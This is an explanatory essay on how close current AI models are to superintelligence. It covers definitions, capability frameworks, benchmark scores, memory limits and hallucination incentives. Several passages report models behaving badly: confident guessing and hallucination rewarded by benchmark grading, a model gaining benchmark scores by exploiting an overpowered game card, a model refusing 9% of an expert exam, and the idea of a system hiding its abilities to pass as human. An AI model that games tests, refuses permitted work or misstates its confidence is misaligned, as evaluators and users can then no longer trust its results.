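# How far current AI is from superintelligence, domain by domain

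## What superintelligence means and how the distance to it is measured

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that would outperform people, including large groups of experts, at virtually every task people care about. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold: a system roughly as capable as a median human at most cognitive tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that neither exists yet, because current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. How far these models are from superintelligence depends on the threshold used, and researchers have proposed several over nearly three decades.

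### Bostrom's definition and its three forms

Most writers start from the definition in philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on (a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue) and whether it has experiences. It excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom did not count them as intellects, and they do worse than a single brain in many fields; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

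Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* kept the definition broad, describing a mind that far outdoes people "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). The book also distinguishes three forms, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do tasks that other animals cannot.

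The three forms suit different work. A person running at ten times normal speed finds a single fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel finish only a little sooner than one, unless they find a clever way to divide the search. Collectives do best on work that splits into parts, though communication among their members slows them down. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually lead to the others, so that in the long run all three can do the same tasks. The differences still matter when judging a current system, since a model can run very fast and in many copies while the quality of its thinking is quite ordinary.

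### Levels of performance and breadth

A definition like Bostrom's sets an end point but no intermediate stages. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on "levels of AGI", instead rates systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Above the lowest levels, performance is a percentile among adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's written English is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

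| Level | Performance | Examples at a single task |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | grammar checkers, image generators |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) |
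| 5, Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structure), Stockfish (chess) |

Each level has a narrow version, for a clearly scoped task, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system is rated at a general level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. It may be far above that level on some tasks, and researchers call such an uneven profile jagged. Morris and colleagues define ASI as a general system at level 5, and they placed the chatbots of September 2023 at level 1, "Emerging AGI".

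AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, is not a superintelligence, because it does only one thing. The same is true of AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists can. Machines have beaten people at complex calculation and information retrieval for decades, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out, and nobody took that for general intelligence.

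So breadth matters most, and DeepMind's scheme treats it crudely. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scheme has nothing between narrow and general, and they proposed five levels of generality. A worse problem for superintelligence is that Level 5 compares a system only with individual people. A system could design jet engines better than any engineer alive but not as well as the firm that builds them. OpenAI's scale of AI progress included a level for AI doing the "work of an organization", and Fortune (2024) noted that DeepMind's had no such level. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also places superintelligence above collective human expertise, and uses "full" AGI for systems that match or exceed individual experts.

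### The Google DeepMind bar

Genewein and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the levels paper, moved the comparison from individuals to groups. They define ASI as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The system must beat the best that a large, well-coordinated group, recruited from the whole human population, could hypothetically achieve, whether through its single best member or a team of the ideal size.

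They compare an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many people as work in an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts work on one problem for ten years with the technology, education and textbooks of 2010. An ASI reliably does better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. At the low end, ten thousand experts working for ten years is 100,000 person-years, which an ASI would have to beat in about one year.

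The experts are limited to the tools of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a bar set relative to human performance would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, the experts could spend their decade inventing a superintelligence and then give it the problem, and no machine could clear that bar. The 2010 limit rests on the judgment that ten years would not be enough to do this with the tools of that year.

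They considered another definition, which they call "human obsolescence". Under it, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. This bar is higher, possibly much higher, because people who amplify their own abilities with AI might keep contributing far into the range of superintelligence. The name can also mislead, because even when people add no thinking of their own, they are still needed to use the system for things that people find worthwhile. They kept the definition with the ten-year experts.

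Genewein and colleagues write that a system matching human experts across a broad set of tasks, but surpassing them at none, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and ASI. That seems right. No human is an expert in contract law, surgery and topology at once, and a system that was could connect fields whose specialists never meet. Because it would be software, its owners could also run many copies of it. Whether fifty thousand copies of one expert could match a research field is partly a question of coordination, and Genewein and colleagues list it among the open questions. Human groups offer little guidance, since *Superintelligence 5* looked for evidence on how much more intelligent they become as they grow and did not find much of an answer.

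Behind these informal bars stands a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. It rates an agent π by its performance in every computable environment μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all μ

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, so it can't be used to test real systems. Genewein and colleagues use it to describe intelligence as a continuum, with the median human and ASI at different points and a theoretical maximum at the end. On this view, the exact threshold for ASI matters less than the large gap between AGI and ASI.

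### More speed and more copies, or better thinking

Digital systems have several advantages over brains that widen as computing power grows, and Genewein and colleagues list them:

- Today's language models can take in several books in seconds, and their output speeds up too.
- More computing power also speeds up internal processing, either by running each step faster or by running more steps in parallel.
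- Working memory can be far larger than a person's, and current models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
- A system can move to a better computer, potentially while it is running.
- Its operators can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and then pause, restore or multiply the copies as they need them.
- Copies can share experience by replaying each other's records, and identical copies can even pool the raw signal from which they learn.

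Duplicating a digital expert would take only as long as copying a file, whereas training a second surgeon of equal skill takes years.

In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that precedes the book of the same name, Bostrom (2009) distinguished gains in processing power and memory from better ways of thinking. He called better computational architectures and learning algorithms "qualitative" advantages, and considered them harder to predict than the hardware gains and perhaps more important.

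In practice, making many more attempts can be hard to distinguish from having more insight. A system that tries a million approaches while a person tries ten will find things the person never would have, but only if wrong attempts can be recognised quickly. Otherwise, someone has to judge a million candidates.

The digital advantages could also get in the way of good thinking, according to an argument that Genewein and colleagues attribute to N. Lawrence. In this argument, people communicate through a very narrow channel, which forces them to form deep internal models of the world and of each other. Machines with a wide channel may not need such abstractions and so may never acquire the ability to form them. Training on human writing seems to pass on at least some human abstractions, but it is unclear whether it passes on enough.

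### How researchers measure ability

The standard way to measure this distance is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. On many benchmarks, a score that developers call "superhuman" means only that the model beat average human accuracy on the questions, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). This is a much lower standard than outperforming a research field.

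A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks as the AI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to build a good one. Testers recruit a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and give them the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. The questions stay private, because a model that repeats answers from its training data shows little about its ability. The testers then calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each of ten mental faculties, including perception, memory and social cognition. In practice, baselines are often less rigorous. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites reviews that found small or convenience samples, people and models answering different sets of questions, and results without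 any margin of error.

Testers must also decide whether to test a bare model, which answers a prompt, or an agent, which is a model that takes many steps with tools towards a goal. The software that gives an agent its tools, memory and instructions is called a scaffold or harness. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, since that is what people use, but they admit that the same model then comes out as more intelligent with a better harness, even though the model itself hasn't changed. Tools can also change what a question tests. A question about a historical event tests memory if the system is offline, but tests searching if it can search the web.

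Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that the top systems all score so high that the test no longer separates them. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) recounts that it took about three years for a language model to score above 90% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. FrontierMath, which appeared in November 2024, contains problems that take human experts hours or days. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was scoring 40.7% on its first three tiers and 31.3% on the hardest. Replacement benchmarks are expensive because the hardest questions come from a small supply of elite experts. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) is about this limit.

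Benchmarks favour verifiable tasks because someone has to score the answers. A verifiable task has a quick, automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests or a proof-checking program accepts a proof. A judgement task, such as choosing a research direction, has no settled criterion, or nobody can confirm the answer for years. *ASI-Bench* (2026) observes that even demanding tests typically fix the objective and the evaluation criteria in advance. It uses research projects instead, and withdraws human guidance about method in steps to see whether a system still performs when it must choose its own. Choosing a method is closer to real research than following one, though the testers still choose the project.

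### Why tests for one person cannot register a research field

These measures cover far less work than the Google DeepMind bar. If a very hard benchmark problem takes an expert one eight-hour working day, the bar's ten thousand people working for a decade have about 200 million working hours, or 25 million such days. A decade of research also involves work that is almost entirely missing from a test one person can finish in one sitting. The members of a field choose their own questions, build instruments, follow wrong leads, correct one another, and end up working from results that did not exist when they started.

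Percentiles are little help in measuring ability beyond the top of the human range. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties could match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues caution that no practical sample is likely to capture the full scope of human ability. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* proposes scales on which the share of people who succeed falls by a constant factor B at each level, so that about one person in B⁵ succeeds at level 5. If B were ten, that would be one in 100,000, and just short of level 10 only one of the roughly eight billion people alive would succeed. The scale ends there, so no level corresponds to what a laboratory of five hundred people can do. Some researchers instead measure time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. This is a real improvement,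 but it still covers only tasks that one expert could do. Genewein and colleagues call measuring general intelligence above human level with any finite and practical benchmark an unsolved problem.

Open research problems avoid some of these difficulties. When specialists have tried for years to prove a theorem and failed, their failure is the human baseline. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI results includes a November 2026 proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a statement about quantum speed-ups, formalised in the proof-checking program Lean. Such a proof meets a suitably demanding standard on one problem, but it doesn't show how many other problems the same system would fail on, and it comes from a subject in which a computer can check the answer.

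Showing that a system falls short is much easier. Morris and colleagues note that to rule out AGI at a given level, one only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence. If a good team of experts still beats the system in one major domain, the system is not yet superintelligent, however strong its results elsewhere. That is a reason to examine the domains one at a time, with the same four questions for each.

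1. Compared with which humans? The median adult, the best living specialist and a company of ten thousand are very different opponents, and people have used "superhuman" of victories over each of them.
2. How reliably? Asking a system to do the same complex task several times can produce wildly different results. One success in fifty attempts is a triumph if the task is an open problem in mathematics. In surgery it is a catastrophe.
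3. Over how long a task? A system may do very well on work that takes an expert an afternoon and lose its way on work that takes a month, and the bar for superintelligence is ten years.
4. Who checks the result? A proof checker can settle a theorem without understanding it. A research strategy has no such checker, and if a system really were better at strategy than every available expert, the people marking its work would be worse at the subject than the system.

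## A ten-part profile of what models can and cannot do

A weakness such as poor memory can hold a system back in every domain, so researchers also measure the underlying abilities that many kinds of work depend on. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, on ten such abilities. It sets the bar for AGI at the level of a well-educated adult, which is higher than the median human.

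The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of ability tests. They looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well or badly, and took each group as evidence of one broad ability. Almost all major IQ tests now draw on the theory.

Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, split among narrower abilities. For example, on-the-spot reasoning has four points for induction, two each for deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know and believe), and one each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10, with half the points for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest. The framework describes tasks but has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model by hand, and two graders may disagree.

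| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding text, sound and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
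| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | recognising, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5's profile is extremely uneven, with full marks in mathematics and writing, where training data is plentiful, and zero for storing memories. The memory tasks are ordinary, such as recalling the plot of a film from last weekend or formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. Neither model could do them, so users had to explain everything again in each new conversation.

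These results are from 2025, and the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues has no scores for later models. General ability has risen a good deal since. On a combined index from the research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored 126, the best model of December 2025 scored 155, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026. The index does not show which of the ten abilities improved. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd expected GPT-5.4 to score above the 57%, especially on memory, if it ran inside an agent harness.

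### Workarounds for a missing memory

A harness helps because it lets users work around the missing memory. They put an entire codebase or weeks of correspondence into the context window, the text a model can consider at one time, and the model answers as though it had known the material all along. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strong ability, here working memory for text, covers for a weak one and makes the system look more general than it is. Long contexts take a lot of computing power to process and can overload the mechanism that picks out relevant passages. The window also runs out of room on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated detail.

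A search tool can be a contortion too. Models often fill gaps in their knowledge with invented facts, known as hallucinations, and GPT-5 scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding them. Developers therefore let a model look things up before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This improves the answers but doesn't make the model's own recall more reliable. A store of documents also isn't a memory of experience, because it includes last week's dealings with a client only if someone wrote them down.

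People also use diaries and libraries, and we don't consider them less intelligent for it. It seems fairer to judge a workaround by whether the system gets better at a job with practice, as a new employee does.

### Learning after training

In most current systems, a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, don't change after training. Researchers call the ability to keep improving from experience continual learning. For *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute interviewed experts about what stands between current systems and the automation of most cognitive work. It mainly chose people who think that larger language models will be enough, yet some interviewees thought AGI impossible without continual learning.

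Superintelligence would need it even more, since the Google DeepMind bar is ten years of work by at least ten thousand experts. The largest context windows in common use hold about a million tokens (word fragments), or roughly 750,000 English words. If ten thousand people each wrote a thousand words a day, they would fill one within the first hour. A superintelligence would have to absorb new findings into its weights or have a good substitute, such as frequent retraining or an archive that it keeps organized and searches well. Research fields depend on archives too, but their members also have skill and judgement they never write down.

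Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested the substitutes on sequences of related jobs in six fields. In one, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, with cryptic column names and prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. It scores more if it needs fewer exploratory queries, so remembering how the database works pays off. Halfway through, the testers rename tables and reformat columns, which makes some of that knowledge false. To separate learning from general ability, they ran each system with and without its history and calculated a gain:

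gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context window, gained 25.4%. Purpose-built memory software did no better than this approach. With GPT-5.4, the same approach gained 20.1%, a program that extracts and retrieves memories gained 20.2%, and one that maintains a playbook of lessons gained 8.6% at more than three times the cost. A common failure was reaching a wrong conclusion early and keeping it despite feedback. The maximum score is theoretical, so a skilled human analyst might also fall well short of 100%.

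Newer models have done better on a test that people have also taken. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays an obscure wilderness board game ten times, relying mainly on written notes to keep what it learns. The game has 21 objectives to find and complete, and the better of the model's last two games counts. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported little evidence of learning. By October, GPT-6 Astra had perfect scores in over half its attempts, but Epoch AI found that it got them by exploiting one overpowered card. Although the best human player had also used the card, Epoch AI banned it because it bypasses much of the game's strategy.

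Frontier models now score above the median human player on average, and occasionally match the best. The comparison group was only 13 people, whom the benchmark's creators recruited through their own networks and paid for up to 60 hours of play.

A strong model may play well from the start without learning much, so Epoch AI also compared runs of ten games with runs of two. In July, the eight extra games made no measurable difference or lowered the score. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with the extra games in one setting, and other frontier models completed two or three more. An outside auditor, Generality Labs, thought the setup understated what models could learn, partly because the models left contradictions and irrelevant anecdotes in their notes. It suggested making them reorganise the notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considered keeping notes in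 order part of the skill.

In machine-learning research, memory has so far saved time more than it has improved results. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of three to five related problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. One version of each agent kept its files and history between problems, and another started afresh on each one. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the versions with a history led by 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline they led by 1.2, and only two of the five were still ahead. A fresh agent can apparently rediscover in half an hour most of what can be learned from such a short series. It would not be able to do this with lessons that take a human researcher years to learn, but these experiments were far too short to include any.

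### Images, video and sound

GPT-5 is a multimodal model, meaning it handles images and sound as well as text. It scored 4 out of 10 for vision and 6 out of 10 for hearing, where 10 is the level of a proficient adult. In vision, it got half the points for understanding what a picture or clip shows and two out of three for generating images. In hearing, it received full marks for transcribing speech and two out of three for its own voice, but none for telling similar speech sounds apart, keeping a rhythm or judging music.

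It scored zero for visual reasoning, which includes spotting which flat pattern cannot be folded into a given cube and recognising a rotated shape. It also scored zero for visual scanning, such as tracing a path through a maze, and one out of four for visual working memory, which includes answering questions about a long film.

Vision has improved since then. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 finished the video game Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone, whereas earlier Claude models had struggled even when software gave them extra tools. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about the image of a document without tools, Vellum, a software company, lists Fable 5 first with only 29.8% and GPT-5.5 next with 24.9%. Neither result comes with a measured human score, but many children have finished FireRed, so the game result suggests that models are catching up with people rather than overtaking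 them.

Epoch AI's design choices suggest that spatial reasoning was still a weak point for models in mid-2026. Epoch AI picked a game played almost entirely with cards so that poor visual and spatial reasoning would not hold models back, and it added a text-based route finder for models that struggled with the map. Surgeons, engineers and laboratory scientists can't avoid spatial problems, so a system that needs such help is a long way from outperforming large groups of them.

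### DeepMind's ten faculties

The lack of good human comparisons is a general fault of earlier frameworks, according to Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose own framework also has ten parts. Eight are basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

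The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Hendrycks and colleagues treat general knowledge as a separate ability, but here it is part of memory. Speed does not count as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and networks, though testers should still record it for every task.

Burnell and colleagues' protocol ranks a system against a broad sample of adults on each faculty, which is easier to interpret than points out of ten. A system that beats the median person in nine faculties but not in the tenth is likely to struggle in some real situations, and the profile shows which kind. However, they published only hypothetical profiles, and they found large gaps in existing tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. The older framework is rougher, but it has scores for real models.

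### Are the weights and categories right?

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable, but the choice matters less than one might expect. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no weighting would put GPT-4 ahead. Doubling the weight of memory storage to 20%, and shrinking the other nine to fit, would lower GPT-5's total only from 57% to 51%. The weights within each ability are harder to defend. Planning counts for 1% of the total, the same as rhythm, so a system that could not plan at all might in principle still score 99%.

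A more serious problem is that adding up scores lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaced the ordinary average of the ten scores s₁ to s₁₀ with a generalised mean:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and at p = 0 it gives the geometric mean. The weakest abilities count for more as p falls. Averaging the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (its total in the first version of the Hendrycks paper) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

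A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with an arbitrary tiny positive number, which affects the result. GPT-5's geometric mean was 16%, but it would be about 8% if that number were a thousand times smaller. If the memory storage score alone rose from 0 to 30%, the geometric mean would rise to about 55%, while the ordinary average would rise by three points. Either total can mislead, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile, since a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would still have a kind of amnesia.

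Another objection is that machine abilities may not divide up the way human ones do. The ten abilities are patterns in how people differ from one another, and software may not show the same patterns. Burnell and colleagues largely agree. Language models take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, and some AI systems perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Burnell and colleagues test what a system can do rather than how it does it, so they avoid building tests around short-term and long-term memory, which are mechanisms of the human brain.

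That answers much of the objection. If a job requires someone to recall last month's decisions, a system that can't will fail at it, whatever its internal structure. But a list of human abilities will miss anything that machines can do and people cannot, which is what Bostrom meant by quality superintelligence.

### Why a full score would mean only human level

Hendrycks and colleagues use a score of 100% to describe one highly proficient, well-educated person, not the combined knowledge and skills of all such people. They define superintelligence separately, following Bostrom.

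The scale also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already had 10 out of 10 for mathematics in 2025, and a system that proves open conjectures would get the same score. A system gets the same one point for reading speed whether it reads as fast as a person or reads several books in seconds. Superintelligence might still arrive before any system gets a full score. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI that can do all AI research without human help could arrive before or after AGI, and could then lead to superintelligence.

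## Language: expert questions, conversation and truthfulness

GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing, which puts it level with one well-educated adult. A system with superintelligence in language would have to answer questions correctly across all recorded knowledge, in every major language, and estimate accurately how likely each answer was to be right. It would also have to write and argue better than the best writers and editors working together. Its competition would be thousands of specialists in a good library, who can check a source, ask a colleague or report that nobody knows.

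No single test covers all of this, and researchers have measured factual knowledge much more thoroughly than prose.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test of expert knowledge is *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, collected from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another gives a verse of Psalm 104 in Hebrew and asks which syllables end in a consonant, according to recent research on a medieval tradition of pronunciation. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer. *Nature* published the study in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

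Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions. They first had to try each question on several leading models. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one got it right. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions had passed this test. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored these and suggested improvements, and the organisers and a group of trusted reviewers chose the final set.

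The first scores were therefore low partly by design, and they have risen quickly since:

| Model | Reported | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | early 2025 | 2.7% | – |
| o1 | early 2025 | 8.0% | – |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 48.4% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | – | 57.2% |
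| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | – | 67.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | – | 74.2% |

The two scores from early 2025 come from Phan and colleagues, and the Gemini score comes from Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5 gives that model's results, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the last three. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Their estimate was slightly too early for models working without tools.

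"With tools" means that a model can search the web, open documents and run code. An online digest of Anthropic's results, *Humanity's Last Exam*, describes how the company tried to stop Mythos Preview from finding the answers online. It blocked sites known to discuss the exam and had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read every transcript. Any answer that came from a source about the exam counted as wrong. Tools added 7.9 percentage points for Mythos Preview and 5.5 for Mythos 5. These gains are modest, as expected, because contributors wrote the questions to resist a quick search.

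Safety filters can lower a score too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam and scored 53%. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, it got about 58% of the remaining questions right, close to the 59.0% for Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's models also scored high in outside testing. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* lists Opus 5.5 at 61.4% and Fable 5.1 at 59.1%, each about six points below the score with tools that Anthropic reports for the same model.

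Human experts score around 90% in their own fields, according to Live Science. Nobody is an expert in a hundred subjects, so the best models almost certainly beat any individual who sits the whole exam. But if that figure is right, a panel with one expert for each subject would score about 90%, about 16 points above Fable 5.2. Such a panel would have only about a hundred people, so even matching it would fall far short of the Google DeepMind bar.

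The exam also leaves out much of what experts do with language. The reviewers' instructions ruled out questions that ask for a proof or an explanation, questions about ethics, and anything open to personal interpretation. Every question had to be in English. Phan and colleagues write that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with a definite answer, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do independent research.

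### Errors in the answer key

The 90% figure for human experts is hard to reconcile with the exam's error rate, because an expert who answered every question correctly would lose marks wherever the answer key was wrong. Reviewers did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later had experts audit a sample of 200 questions, and estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the public set and about 18% of a subset in biology, chemistry and health.

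The filter probably made the errors more common. If a contributor's answer was wrong, a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong, and the question would go through to review.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, several models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 using corrections that two expert teams had proposed independently, and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions fixed ambiguous wording or faulty notation, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers.

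Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam than on the original. On questions where the original problem or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. Models helped find the errors and suggest repairs, so part of that gain may come from a new answer key that favours the answers models tend to give. Even so, the original exam seems to understate what the best models know. Fable 5.2 might score above 80% on a corrected version, although a gain measured on older models may not carry over to a newer one.

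### Passing for a person

In the classic test of conversation, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge chatted with another participant and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was human. Judges who could not tell the difference would choose the machine about half the time.

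Judges in a Turing test chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, significantly more often than they chose the real person. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 56%, not significantly different from chance. Both models had instructions to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 fell to 36%. GPT-4o, also without them, scored 21%, slightly less than the 23% for ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions.

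GPT-4.5 beat the human in 36% of games with one set of instructions and in 73% with another. Its knowledge was the same in both cases. The instructions changed only how well it imitated a person, so the test mainly measures imitation. A system much better than people would have to hold back to pass, because writing a flawless summary of Finnish tax law in three seconds would reveal that it wasn't human. The 73% result shows that the model fitted the judges' idea of a person better than a real person did, but it doesn't show that the content of its answers was better.

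Models can imitate people in smaller languages too. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for a model. In 36 games, the judges' final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by the number of games gives a score of 0.03, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. The model met the passing criterion the researchers had set in advance. But with so few games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, so judges may be somewhat better than chance.

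### Why models state falsehoods with confidence

Models often give confident answers when they don't know something, where a good reference librarian would admit it. Phan and colleagues had each model rate its confidence in its exam answers from 0 to 100%. They then calculated a calibration error, a kind of average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A model has an error of zero if it is right half the time when its stated confidence is 50%, and so on up the scale. The errors ranged from 73% to 89%. GPT-4o had the largest, and since it got only 2.7% of the questions right, its stated confidence must usually have been around 90%.

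*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a model that predicts text well will produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions, such as error-free training data. The proof concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. If a birthday appears only once in the training data, the model has little basis for telling it apart from other plausible dates. Under the proof's assumptions, the rate of invented facts is close to the share of patternless facts that appear exactly once in the data.

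A model could still avoid giving a false answer by saying it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the way developers grade models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 1% sure then has an expected score of 0.01 if it guesses and zero if it admits ignorance, so it should always guess.

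A different scoring rule removes the incentive. The testers announce a confidence threshold t, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", and subtract t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is:

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

This is zero when c equals t and positive only when c is higher, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above the threshold. For example, if t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. At 60% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 90%, it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so the model should answer.

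Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards, because adding separate tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight of the most widely cited benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, and none gives credit for expressing uncertainty. It also points to training on human ratings, which can reward a confident answer whether or not it is correct.

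The argument explains why a model would guess even when its estimated confidence is low. It doesn't explain why a model would report 90% confidence in answers that are nearly always wrong. A model this overconfident would still answer at a confidence threshold of 0.75, and would lose many points. The new scoring rule would help most if developers also used it in training, where those losses could teach the model to estimate its confidence better.

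### How often current models give false answers

Newer models know more, but many still guess when they don't know. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is a benchmark of factual recall. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of declining, counting only the questions it did not get right. Its main index subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which is the threshold rule with t at 0.5.

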